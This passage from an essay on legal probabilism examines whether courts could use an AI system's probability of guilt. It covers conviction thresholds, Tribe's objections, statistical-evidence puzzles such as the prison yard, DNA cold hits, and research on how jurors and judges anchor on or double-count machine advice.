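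People usually take k from the English jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Dhami, in *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, notes that scholars have put the standard at about 90% on this basis. According to *Taking Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Seriously*, John Adams, the future American president, used a ratio of 5 to 1 when he defended soldiers after the Boston Massacre, and earlier writers mention 20 to 1 and even 99 to 1. These ratios give thresholds of 83%, 95% and 99%.

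Blackstone was comparing numbers of mistakes, however, while k is how many times worse a wrongful conviction is than a mistaken acquittal. A threshold of 91% therefore doesn't guarantee ten mistaken acquittals for every wrongful conviction. Suppose a calibrated system gives 900 defendants a 95% probability of guilt and another 100 defendants 50%. A court with a 91% threshold would convict the 900, about 45 of them innocent, and acquit the 100, about 50 of them guilty, which is roughly one mistaken acquittal for every wrongful conviction.

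Kaplan and Cullison's full model also counts the value of correct verdicts. In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe gives an example in which a juror scores convicting a guilty person at 1, acquitting an innocent one at 2/3, acquitting a guilty one at 1/2 and convicting an innocent one at 0. A wrongful conviction scores 2/3 less than the correct verdict and a mistaken acquittal scores 1/2 less, so k, the ratio of these losses, is 4/3 and the threshold for conviction is 4/7, or 57%. Few people would accept that threshold, although the scores behind it don't look outrageous.

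Tribe also doubts that k is a fixed quantity. A juror might think it worse to convict an innocent man when his guilt had seemed just over 50% likely than when it had seemed virtually certain. In that case k depends on P, so nobody can set the threshold before looking at the probability.

The value of k may also depend on who the defendant is. Kaplan suggested that courts usually keep earlier convictions from the jury because jurors might decide that wrongly convicting such a person would do little harm. A juror who knew about Reed's two thefts might set k at 3, which makes the threshold 75%, and convict him at an 80% probability of guilt. Tribe answers that if the model allows this reasoning and the law forbids it, the model has left out something that matters legally.

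Even an agreed threshold needs a rule about what it applies to. In one Illinois murder case, the judge told the jurors to convict if "each one of these propositions has been proved beyond a reasonable doubt", according to Illinois Courts. Suppose Reed's jury must likewise be satisfied that he was in the house, that he had no right to be there and that he meant to steal. If each has a probability of 95% and they are independent, the probability of all three is:

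0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86%

With a 91% threshold, a jury that judged the propositions one at a time would convict, but a jury that judged them together would acquit. The gap is usually smaller in practice, because a man who forced the back door at night almost certainly had no right to be inside. Some legal probabilists would apply the threshold only to the whole charge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An AI system's probability of guilt would also have to apply to the whole charge, but judges who instruct jurors as the Illinois judge did would need to change their instructions.

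### How courts and surveys have treated the question

Courts have mostly refused to name a figure. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), the Nevada Supreme Court reversed a conviction after the trial judge told prospective jurors that, on a scale from zero to ten, reasonable doubt was about "seven and a half, if you had to put it on a scale". The reversal was also partly because the judge had added to the definition of reasonable doubt that Nevada's legislature requires. The court called the concept "inherently qualitative" and said that quantifying it might lower the prosecution's burden and confuse the jury. The concern about a lower burden is fair for 75%, which is odds of only 3 to 1, but much less convincing for 99%.

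Some judges object even to defining "beyond reasonable doubt" in words. Buisman (2024), in *Definite Convictions*, writes that the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Chicago, forbids judges and lawyers to define the phrase for jurors. Buisman argues that this ban fails to protect defendants, because psychological research shows that jurors without a definition convict people on uncertain evidence.

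At least one court has used a number to overturn a finding of guilt. The only evidence against a boy accused of robbery in Washington, D.C., was the victim's identification, and she rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) recounts that two of the three appeal judges held that this was not enough. The dissenting judge called the whole effort to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". The majority cited a 1971 survey by Rita Simon and Linda Mahan and said that very few judges, if any, would accept a probability of 80%, but about a third of the judges in that survey had put the standard at 80%. The majority also came close to treating the woman's confidence as the probability of guilt, although a confident witness can be wrong.

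In *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, Simon and Mahan asked judges to translate "beyond a reasonable doubt" into a probability. Other researchers have since asked judges and the public similar questions. The table gives some of the average answers, with the Nevada judge's figure for comparison. The last column shows the value of k that would justify each figure.

| Who gave the figure | Probability needed to convict | Implied k |
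| --- | --- | --- |
| 480 adults eligible for jury service (Horowitz and Kirkpatrick, 1996) | 61% | 1.6 |
| The trial judge in *McCullough* | 75% | 3 |
| 69 jurors (Simon and Mahan) | 79% | 3.8 |
| State and federal judges (Simon and Mahan) | 89% | 8 |
| 195 federal judges (McCauliff, 1982) | 90.3% | 9 |

Individual answers varied widely around these averages. Another third of Simon and Mahan's judges answered 100%. Under the threshold rule, that would make k infinite and every conviction wrong, so these judges were probably describing how sure they felt rather than a probability at which they would convict. In Saunders's 2005 survey, 130 business people gave answers from 50% to 99.9%. A small survey published with the Second Circuit's *Vargas v. Keane* (1996) compared different wordings of the instruction, and the average answers ranged from 79.4% to 93.9%.

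Jurors may not distinguish the criminal standard from the civil one. Simon and Mahan's jurors put the civil standard at 73%, only six points below their figure for criminal trials, while the judges' two figures were 28 points apart. In a 1985 experiment with mock jurors, Kagehiro and Stanton found that rewording the definition made no difference to verdicts, but people acquitted more often when the standard was given as 91% than as 51%. Saunders argues that the American constitution's guarantee of equal protection requires a numerical standard, because otherwise two juries can reach different verdicts on the same facts only because they interpret "beyond reasonable doubt" differently.

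These findings weaken the courts' claim that a number would confuse jurors more than words do. They also show that if Reed's jury saw the 80% without a threshold, a juror who thinks 79% is enough would convict him and one who wants 89% would acquit him, even if they agreed about all the evidence. Professional judges in countries such as France would face the same difficulty, because comparative lawyers generally treat the standards there as equivalent to reasonable doubt (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2020).

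### Tribe's objections and the replies

Tribe argues that numbers crowd out whatever is hard to count. The palm print on the knife is his main example. Finkelstein and Fairley's table takes a juror who started at 25% to 99.7%. But the killer might have worn gloves or wiped the knife, and someone might have framed the boyfriend. If each of these has a 10% chance, the print has a probability of 0.9 if the boyfriend did it. If he did not, it has a probability of about 0.101, which is the 10% chance of a frame-up plus the 1 in 1,000 chance of a coincidence. Then:

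(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.101 × 0.75) ≈ 75%

When k is 10, that changes the verdict from guilty to not guilty. Tribe thinks Finkelstein and Fairley overlooked the possibility of a frame-up because it was awkward to fit into the formula, and that jurors would be at least as likely to overlook it. Jurors might also forget that the 99.7% is only the probability that the boyfriend used the knife, not the probability that he meant to kill.

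Tribe used Bayes's theorem to expose this error, as the decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out to him. Tribe agreed, and said he objected to using such methods formally in a trial, not to mathematical analysis. He also objects mainly to partial quantification, in which only some of the evidence gets a number. In theory, an AI system that reported a complete probability of guilt would include the risk of a frame-up. But it would still need a figure for that risk, and Tribe expects that no evidence would be available to supply one. Experiments can test whether people who see a number neglect the other evidence.

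Tribe's next objection concerns the presumption of innocence, which he regards as a way of treating people, not an estimate of whether they are guilty. Even if jurors privately suspect that most defendants are guilty, he thinks society should speak of the accused as innocent, and jurors should reach no judgment, even a tentative one, until they have heard everything the accused has to say. In his view, jurors can't withhold judgment if they must name a starting probability of guilt.

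One reply is that jurors need not set a prior at the start of the trial. They could hear all the evidence and only then ask how likely guilt would be without the palm print. Tribe anticipated this and answered that the assumption would still come first in their reasoning, whenever they made it. An AI system would choose the starting figure for the jurors, but the assumption would remain, and it would come from a tool the court had approved. If the presumption of innocence is a duty the state owes to the accused, having a machine make the assumption is hardly an improvement.

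Tribe's best-known objection is to naming the threshold. If a jury convicts at 95%, it tells the accused that it recognises a 1 in 20 chance he is innocent and would rather take that chance than demand better proof. Tribe suspects this is immoral in itself, but his argument doesn't depend on that. He argues that if a state openly announces the risk it is willing to take, people may come to think that convicting the innocent is not very serious, and may feel less safe from it themselves.

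Juries risk convicting innocent people whether or not anyone gives them a numerical threshold. Gross and colleagues estimate that 4.1% of people sentenced to death in the United States were innocent, and their juries had heard no threshold. Keeping the threshold vague lets the risk vary with the jurors, so one defendant may face jurors who convict at 61% while another faces jurors who require 90%. A 95% threshold is the lowest probability of guilt at which a jury may convict, so the expected error rate among convicted people can be well below 5%. If their average probability of guilt is 99%, only about 1% of them are innocent.

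Tribe accepts that juries make mistakes, but he distinguishes a system in which perhaps 1 in 100 innocent people is convicted despite every jury's best efforts from one that instructs juries to aim at a 1% error rate. The distinction has some force, since people judge a deliberate risk more harshly than an unintended one. But Tribe would have defendants bear the harm of a vague standard so that the public can keep a reassuring idea of the trial, and he offers no evidence that announcing a threshold would make anyone more callous. His objection also applies when an AI gives a probability but no court names a threshold, because jurors who convict Reed after seeing "95%" on a screen can't easily tell themselves that they had no measurable doubt.

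Tribe adds that jurors who feel they are performing a mechanical task will stop using their intuition and their sense of the community's values. Legal probabilists reply that thresholds can vary with what is at stake in a case, and that jurors who understand numbers need not be intimidated by them. As one tentative exception, Tribe would let a defendant introduce calculations to raise a reasonable doubt, for example by showing how many other people could have left a trace, and would then let the prosecution respond with its own.

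### The prison yard and the rodeo

Some people think that even if courts agreed on a threshold, a probability above it could be the wrong kind of reason to convict. The law professor Charles Nesson gave the standard example in 1979. Twenty-five identically dressed prisoners are in a yard with one guard, who trips and knocks himself out. A witness, too far away to recognise anyone, sees one prisoner hide in a shed while the other 24 kill the guard. The hidden man then rejoins the group. If prosecutors pick one of the 25 at random and charge him with murder, the probability that he is guilty is 24/25, or 96%, which is higher than any average in the surveys above.

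The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had described a civil version two years earlier. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. There were no paper tickets, and nobody can tell who climbed the fence. The probability that any one spectator did not pay is 50.1%, just above the civil threshold.

Most legal scholars and philosophers think both claims should fail, according to Krauss's *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*. Experiments have found that ordinary people are also reluctant to find against a defendant on such evidence. In the rodeo case, part of the reason may be that the same evidence applies equally to every spectator. If a ticket costs $1, the organiser could sue all 1,000 spectators separately and collect $1,000, although only $501 is missing. A court could prevent this by making each spectator pay 50.1 cents, but then 499 people would pay extra for seats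 they had already bought.

The prison yard is a harder case. Koehler and Shaviro (1990), in *Veridical Verdicts*, point out that convicting all 25 prisoners would produce 24 correct verdicts and one wrong one. Acquitting them all would produce 24 wrong verdicts. Under the threshold rule, convicting is better if k is below 24, so anyone who accepts Blackstone's ratio of 10 should convict. Someone who sets k at 100 can acquit without any special theory about statistics. But if the yard held 1,000 prisoners and only one was innocent, each prisoner's probability of guilt would be 99.9%, and most people would probably still hesitate to convict.

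### Explanations for the reluctance

The 96% is entirely a prior probability. The odds of guilt are 24 to 1 for anyone in the yard, and no evidence distinguishes the accused from the others. There are several proposed explanations for why this matters.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that evidence must be causally connected, in a suitable way, to the defendant's guilt. If a witness reports seeing a particular prisoner strike the guard, his striking the guard presumably caused the report. But his guilt did not cause the count of 24 attackers among 25 prisoners, which would be the same if he had been the one in the shed. This describes the difference well, but Thomson admitted that it is hard to say why a court should care about it. Krauss raises the same problem for philosophers who say that a jury must know that the accused is guilty, since courts have not recognised any such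 right.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher discuss a related property called sensitivity. A person's belief is sensitive if they would not have held it if it were false. If the prisoner had hidden in the shed, a witness who could see his face would probably not have accused him, but the probability of his guilt based on the statistics would still have been 96%. Enoch and his colleagues do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake, because insisting on it could make verdicts less accurate.

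They rely instead on incentives. If a court will convict everyone in the yard, a prisoner deciding whether to join the attack gains nothing by hiding in the shed. If it will convict only on evidence that depends on what he does, he has a reason to stay out. The same goes for a spectator deciding whether to pay at the rodeo. A legislature could at least act on this reason. But few people plan their conduct around such unusual cases, and requiring such evidence also creates a bad incentive, since it lets 24 men kill a guard without punishment as long as nobody can tell them apart.

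Martin Smith's explanation is that evidence is good enough to convict only if we would need to explain what went wrong if it turned out to be misleading. If a reliable witness names an innocent man, something must have gone wrong. Perhaps the witness lied or the light was bad. But if the man picked at random from the yard is innocent, nothing has gone wrong. He happened to be the one in 25, just as someone happens to win a lottery.

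### Convictions on a DNA match alone

These explanations face a difficult test in cold hits, where the police find the accused by searching a DNA database. Sometimes the match is the only evidence of who committed the crime. American appeal courts have consistently upheld convictions in such cases, according to research by Andrea Roth that Krauss cites. A Missouri court held that a match is sufficient when the chance of another source is 1 in a quintillion and the DNA's location, quantity and type rule out casual contact. *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes* (Allen and Smiciklas, 2022) notes that the Irish Supreme Court has also upheld a conviction in which DNA was the only evidence of identity.

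These convictions pass Thomson's causal test, because a culprit who leaves DNA at the scene causes the match. They also pass the sensitivity test, because if someone else had left the stain, the search would very probably not have picked out the accused. They give people the right incentive too, since staying away from the crime makes a match very unlikely. But they fail Smith's test. An innocent man who matches by coincidence has been extraordinarily unlucky, but his bad luck needs no more explanation than a lottery win. Smith accepts this result and says it could count against either the convictions or his theory.

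Roth suggests that the probabilities in DNA cases are so high that jurors believe the accused is guilty, not just probably guilty. Krauss replies that the prison yard example is supposed to trouble us however many of the prisoners are guilty, so a higher probability can't be the whole difference between the two cases. Enoch and Fisher give a better answer. A jury that convicts on DNA concludes that the best explanation of the match is that the accused left the stain, while the prison yard evidence includes nothing about the accused that needs explaining.

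The right kind of evidence isn't enough by itself, though. In the earlier example, a database search produced a single match, which had a causal connection with whoever left the stain. But the probability that the man was the source was still only 27%, and no court should convict on that.

### The view that the reluctance is a mistake

Krauss argues that statistical evidence should be sufficient by itself in both criminal and civil trials, because the main purpose of a trial is to find out what happened, and refusing to act on accurate evidence harms victims and anyone a guilty defendant may hurt next. Civil courts already accept statistics where no better proof can exist. For example, they have made drug companies pay damages in proportion to their market shares when nobody could tell whose pills had injured the patient.

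Koehler and Shaviro show how a preference for individual evidence can lead to errors. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. A witness says that it was Blue, and tests show that he identifies the colour correctly 80% of the time. If each company has accidents in proportion to its fleet, then in 100 such accidents he would correctly report 12 of the 15 Blue cabs as Blue, but would also report 17 of the 85 Green cabs as Blue. The probability that the cab really was Blue is therefore:

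12 / (12 + 17) ≈ 41%

A court that trusted the witness and ignored the size of the fleets would hold the Blue company liable and be wrong in most such cases. This is a good argument for letting fact-finders hear the statistics alongside the other evidence, but it doesn't show that statistics alone should be enough, which is Krauss's stronger claim.

Tribe gives a practical reason to resist that claim. He would not let a party win on statistics alone without a plausible explanation for the lack of better evidence. In a real case, prisoners who had just killed a guard would probably have blood on their clothes or injuries on their hands. If prosecutors could skip looking for such evidence, the man in the shed would be convicted even though an investigation might have cleared him. Nesson's example avoids this objection by assuming that no more evidence exists, which investigators can seldom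 assume.

Allen and Smiciklas think the whole debate rests on a false picture of the law. They argue that American law has no general aversion to statistics, and that even purely statistical evidence can support a verdict if it is reliable. They blame the confusion on "weird hypotheticals" that require knowledge no one could have. If they are right, an American court would not reject an AI system's probability for being statistical, but would ask how the system reached the figure and whether it is accurate.

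### Where an AI probability falls

A number based on patterns from other cases can still be evidence about the defendant, unlike the number in the prison-yard case. A juror who doubts an identification made in the dark also relies on what she knows about other witnesses. The ratio of 100 for Reed's shoe mark comes from other people's shoes, but the mark is still evidence about Reed because it probably would not have matched his shoe if someone else had been the burglar.

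It matters more where the number gets its size. Imagine two systems that both give Reed 80%. One reaches it as before, by starting at odds of 1 to 25 and multiplying by 100 for the shoe mark. The other starts at 70%, the share of past burglary defendants who were guilty, and finds that everything in Reed's file together has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7:

7/3 × 1.7 ≈ 4, or 4 to 1

The first system's figure depends mostly on the shoe mark and would almost certainly have been far lower if Reed's shoes had not matched. The second system's figure depends mostly on facts about other people. It would probably have been near 70% even if Reed had been asleep all night, just as the man in the shed is assigned a 96% probability of guilt. If Reed's earlier thefts raise the starting figure, that figure is also partly evidence of a propensity to commit crime, which courts tend to exclude when deciding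 guilt.

Such a starting figure puts some innocent people at greater risk of conviction than others. Suppose two innocent men face equally strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 30. One starts at odds of 1 to 10 and ends at 3 to 1, or 75%. The other belongs to a group with more past convictions, so the system starts him at 1 to 2, and he ends at 15 to 1, or 94%. With a threshold of 91%, only the second man is convicted, because of his group's past convictions.

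A court could detect this in a program such as JusticeBRD, because an expert could list its starting odds and likelihood ratios. When a language model reads the file and returns "80%", the court can't see how much of that figure comes from the starting odds and how much from the evidence. Researchers could get a rough idea by deleting the shoe mark, the neighbour and the alibi from the file and asking again. If the model still returned 70% when the file contained only the fact that police had charged Reed with burglary, most of the 80% would come from the charge rather than from evidence about what he did that night.

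## How jurors and judges respond to numbers and machine advice

The case for the number assumes that fact-finders decide better when they know it. Imagine a juror who saw the neighbour hesitate in the witness box and who, left to herself, would put Reed's probability of guilt at 40%. The system read only a transcript, so it missed the hesitation and reports 80%. She might respond in any of these ways:

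| Response | What she does | Where she ends up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation bias | Accepts the machine's figure although she has good reason to reject it | 80% |
| Anchoring | Starts from the machine's figure and does not move far enough away from it | Perhaps 65% |
| Distrust | Ignores the figure because a machine produced it | 40% |
| Double counting | Treats the figure as one more piece of evidence and multiplies her own odds by 4 | 73% |

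Distrusting the machine gives the best answer here only because she has information the machine lacks. If she had forgotten about the shoe mark, ignoring the machine would be a mistake.

Double counting is the hardest of these to notice, because the juror seems to be following Bayes's theorem. Suppose she starts at even odds and the evidence takes her to 9 to 1, or 90%. The system has read the same evidence and also reports 90%. If she treats its report as fresh evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, she gets:

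9 × 9 = 81, or 81 to 1

Combining the two figures gives 98.8%, but they are not independent, because she and the system have read the same file. She has learned nothing new about the crime, yet with a threshold of 95% she would now convict someone she would have acquitted a minute earlier.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, distinguishes recorded facts, which a judge and a machine can both use, from facts only the judge sees, such as remorse. The juror should use the 80% with the same distinction in mind. She can start from the machine's odds of 4 to 1 and adjust them only for what it missed. If the neighbour's hesitation was six times as likely with Reed innocent as with Reed guilty, the odds become 4 × 1/6, or 2 to 3, which is her original 40%. To do this, she has to know what the machine took into account.

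### When the machine is wrong about guilt

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) came close to testing the proposal in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from written testimony, with help from a fictitious system described to them as AI. The system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, agreeing with the testimony in the first two cases and contradicting it in the third. Half the participants saw each rating before giving their own judgment, and the others saw it afterwards.

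In the third case, 66% of the people who had not yet seen the system's wrong rating judged the case correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. When asked to confirm or change the rating, only 25 of the 150 endorsed it, while 67 chose "medium", which counted as an error because the testimony clearly pointed one way. Because few people simply obeyed the system, this looks more like anchoring than automation bias.

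In a second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers rated guilt from 0 to 100 across nine cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence but the system rated guilt as highly probable, people who saw the system's rating put guilt at 28 on average, compared with 18 for those who didn't. When the witnesses pointed to guilt but the system pointed to innocence, the averages were 71 for people who saw the rating and 80 for those who didn't. A shift of about ten points would not change the verdict in cases this clear, but it could in a close one.

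The cases where the system was right weakly suggest that people did not count the testimony twice. When the witnesses and the system both pointed to guilt, people who had seen the rating averaged 81, compared with 78 for those who had not. When both pointed to innocence, the averages were 17 and 19. Neither difference was statistically significant by itself, and double counting should have made the answers much more extreme. But the system gave only a rating of "high" or "low", and a precise "90%" might tempt more people to double count.

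Anchoring also affects professionals. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found anchoring in AI-assisted pathology, and time pressure made it stronger. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, which protects them from bad advice but may also lead them to ignore good advice. Most jurors have no experience checking a machine's judgments of guilt, and they may be in a hurry to finish.

### Whether people distrust machines

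In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019, *Algorithm appreciation*) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This gives some reason to doubt that jurors would dismiss a machine's advice, but the tasks included numerical estimates and forecasts, which people may consider more suitable for a computer than a criminal verdict.

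In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) ran two experiments, each with about 1,700 people in Japan. Participants read about a murder case and then learned that a judge and an AI disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison or receive a suspended sentence. It made no difference which of the two had recommended prison, even when the defendant had killed a violent husband, a case where the researchers expected people to prefer a human's judgment.

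Watamura and colleagues suggest that jurors may give the two opinions equal weight. But every participant saw both opinions, so the result would be the same if people had ignored them and decided from the facts. Guilt was already settled, and the question was about the sentence.

Public opinion is unlikely to push courts to review machine advice carefully. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. People thought machine decisions were less fair than human ones, but the gap disappeared overall when a human reviewed the machine's recommendation, even minimally, and had the final say. A judge who glanced at an 80% probability of guilt and agreed with it might satisfy much of the public.

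### Mock jurors and statistical evidence

The judge in Collins predicted that few juries could resist giving too much weight to a number. Psychologists began testing this kind of claim in the 1980s, and their results mostly suggest that jurors give numbers too little weight.

Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, gave 144 students a case in which a man in a ski mask had robbed a liquor store. Police arrested a suspect nearby and found the mask in a bin. The students estimated the probability of guilt, then read that the suspect's hair was indistinguishable from a hair in the mask. Half were told that the hairs would have only a 2% chance of matching if he was innocent. The others were told that 2% of people have such hair, or about 20,000 in a city of a million.

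| | Told "2% chance if innocent" | Told "2% of people, about 20,000" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average estimate before the hair evidence | 27% | 22% |
| Average estimate after it | 72% | 53% |
| Answered exactly 98%, as the prosecutor's fallacy implies | 22% | 4% |
| Gave the match no weight, as the defence fallacy implies | 8% | 17% |

The two descriptions contain the same information about the match, yet the final estimates differ by 19 points. Even the higher average, 63%, was well below the 93% average that Thompson and Schumann calculated by applying Bayes's theorem, with a likelihood ratio of 50, to each student's own starting estimate. Going from the overall starting average of 25% to 63% implies a likelihood ratio of only about 5.

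The students may have been more sensible than this makes them look. The ratio of 50 is correct only if the examiner never wrongly reports a match. A student who thought there was a 10% chance of such a mistake should have used a ratio of about 8. Some may also have overstated their first estimate because they avoided very low numbers, which would make the calculated 93% too high.

Thompson and Schumann dealt with the second problem in another experiment, with 73 students. The students read about a detective who thinks a suspect is 10% likely to be the killer, then learns that the suspect has the killer's blood type, which 1 person in 100 has. The probability should rise to 92%. After reading an argument for the prosecutor's fallacy and another for the defence fallacy, the students gave an average estimate of 28%. More than two-thirds called the defence's argument correct, and only 22% realised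 that both arguments were wrong.

The order of the arguments also affected students' answers, even after they had read both. Students who read the prosecution's argument first gave an average of 42%, then 29% after reading the defence's reply. Those who started with the defence gave 18%, then 20%.

*Probabilistic Scientific Evidence* (Goodman, 1986) found a similar reluctance to rely on statistics in two jury simulations, with 233 and 223 participants. The mock jurors gave the figures too little weight and made many mistakes when questioned about them, but they did not commit the prosecutor's fallacy. In the second simulation, an arson case, neither the wording of the statistic nor a visual aid significantly affected the verdicts.

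Thompson and Newman (2015) later compared more formats in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*. They gave 541 people recruited online either a DNA match or a shoeprint match, which an expert described with a random match probability, a likelihood ratio or a verbal label. People convicted more often on stronger DNA evidence whichever format the expert used. For shoeprints, verdicts depended on the strength of the evidence only when the expert gave a random match probability. The likelihood ratio of 100 for Reed's shoe mark might therefore affect a jury little more than a ratio of 10 would.

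No format for presenting the strength of evidence has proved clearly best. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) note in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* that researchers have tended to study statements about the strength of evidence in general, not likelihood ratios in particular. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) point out in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* that most experiments also used written testimony and did not explain what a likelihood ratio means. Real jurors usually hear an expert speak and can watch a lawyer question the figure.

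These findings weaken the general claim that numbers overwhelm jurors, including Tribe's fear that they crowd out evidence that is hard to quantify. They are less reassuring about a probability of guilt. People have to combine a match probability with the other evidence, and they seem to give it too little weight partly because they don't know how to do that. The 80% already combines the evidence, so someone who intuitively arrives at 63% from a 2% match might simply accept 93% if a screen displayed it.

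Jurors combine statistics badly and software does not, so accepting the 93% would be an improvement if it were right. This is probably the best psychological argument for the proposal. But the machine's figure also contains judgments about witnesses and alibis that jurors can't see, whereas the students in Thompson and Schumann's experiments knew where the 2% came from. *Statistical Theatre* argues, partly from Collins and the Clark case, that numbers can persuade people more than they should when the assumptions behind them are hidden.

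### Judges who receive risk scores

The best evidence of what happens when people's liberty is at stake comes from courts that give judges a prediction of what a defendant will do next. Experiments with volunteers can't show this.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses age and criminal history to score the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation, either cash bail or release on a signature. Judges received the scores and the recommendation in a randomly selected set of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases.

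Judges made the recommended choice in 75.5% of cases when they saw the machine's recommendation and in 70% when they did not. Seeing it did not measurably change the share of wrong decisions. A decision counted as wrong if the judge demanded cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or released someone on a signature and that person then missed court or offended. Following the recommendation every time would have led to more unnecessary demands for cash bail.

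The 70% shows why agreeing with a machine is poor evidence of obeying it. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. The officials' low rate of disagreement may well be due to automation bias, but nobody can tell how large the effect is without knowing how often they would have agreed with the tool if they had not seen its rating.

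Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the use of risk scores in sentencing in Virginia. Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But they also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, and the study detected no gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. In an earlier version of the study, judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

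A newer study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia is more favourable to the tool. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, judges who used it imposed markedly less jail time on low-risk offenders, though they still appeared to treat Black offenders more harshly. The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other, because a tool can help one group of defendants without reducing imprisonment overall.

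Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on judges, with little sign of over-reliance. Whether a judge should override a score depends on what else the judge knows. In one study they review, some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

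An experiment's design may also affect how judges respond to a score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models how a judge's response can depend on the way researchers assign cases. A judge who sees a recommendation in half of the cases may treat it differently from one who sees it in all of them.

### What changes when the question is guilt

A bail judge eventually learns whether the people released came back to court, and can adjust how much to trust the score. Jurors almost never find out whether a defendant like Reed committed the crime. Most serve on only one case, so the gradual loss of interest seen in Virginia could not happen with them.

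A probability of guilt would also bear more directly on the verdict than a risk score does on a sentence. A sentencing judge can accept that a man has a 60% risk of reoffending and still choose a short sentence, because punishment also depends on the seriousness of the crime. The Virginia judges who departed from the scores may have done so for reasons like this. A juror who believes the 80% only has to decide whether it is high enough to convict.

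Double counting would probably be worse as well. The Public Safety Assessment uses a few facts about a person's past, while the bail judge also hears about the circumstances of the arrest, so much of the judge's information is separate from the score. A system that estimated guilt would use nearly everything the jurors had heard. To test whether fact-finders count the same material twice, researchers need to know what information the fact-finders had. According to *Triage Score* (2026), a newer randomised trial of the Assessment in Utah recorded all the information available to judges, so such a study looks possible, at least in bail cases.

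### Warnings and other remedies

Courts usually respond to risky evidence with a warning. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allows judges to consider risk scores only with written cautions about their limits. *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* tested these cautions on 878 Americans with jury experience, who judged fifty past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed people's estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. They also did not help people identify who would reoffend. Plainer language and information about the tool's low accuracy made little difference.

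A warning that a tool is often wrong doesn't help anyone identify its errors. It would be more useful to tell Reed's jury that the 80% already includes the shoe mark and was calculated on the assumption that the neighbour was reliable. Jurors could then adjust for the hesitation without counting the shoe mark again. This explanation is meant to prevent double counting, which the Wisconsin cautions were not designed to do, and it would need to be tested separately.

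Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer has had mixed results. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested again. People who made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, and could then revise it, were more accurate than people who saw the algorithm's first or never saw it.

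In Agudo's own experiments, the benefit of judging a case before seeing the machine's rating did not last. In the third case, where the rating was wrong, 66% of the people who judged first were correct, but only 43% were correct after seeing the rating. That was not significantly better than the 34% among people who saw it from the start. These results may differ from Green and Chen's because Agudo measured the effect only where the machine was wrong, while Green and Chen's average included cases where its advice helped. Jurors can't know whether the machine's advice is wrong in the case before them.

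Another approach is to give advice only when it seems likely to help. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, found in a large experiment that this led to better decisions than giving advice every time. In a criminal trial, the system would have to predict when jurors were about to make a mistake, and it could learn to do that only from past verdicts known to be wrong. Jurors who knew how the system worked might also draw conclusions when it gave no advice.

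### A jury without reasons and a judge who must give them

Suppose all twelve jurors see the 80% estimate before they deliberate. Without it, one might start at 30% and another at 90%, and discussion could expose what each had overlooked. A shared anchor pulls their estimates toward 80%, so they may take their agreement as confirmation when it comes partly from having seen the same number.

A judge's written reasons can expose some mistakes that a jury's verdict would not. If a judge writes that the evidence proves guilt and that the system's 90% "further supports" this conclusion, an appeal court can see that the judge counted the same evidence twice. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments in which professional judges, too, showed anchoring.

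Written reasons can also misdescribe how a judge decided. In one study in the same review, judges claimed to consider many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In another, a rule with only two factors best described how three-quarters of the participants made bail decisions. A judge anchored by the 80% could write a sincere judgment about the shoe mark and the neighbour without mentioning the number, and perhaps without realising that it had influenced the decision.

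A court could reduce this risk by requiring the judge to file provisional reasons before opening the machine's report, then explain any change. Agudo's results suggest that a wrong number could still lead the judge away from a correct first view. But an appeal court would have both versions and could ask what the judge had learned between them. Jurors could also record a vote before seeing the report, but unless they also gave reasons, the record would show only that some had changed their minds.

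## Whether the accused can challenge the number, and what the law allows

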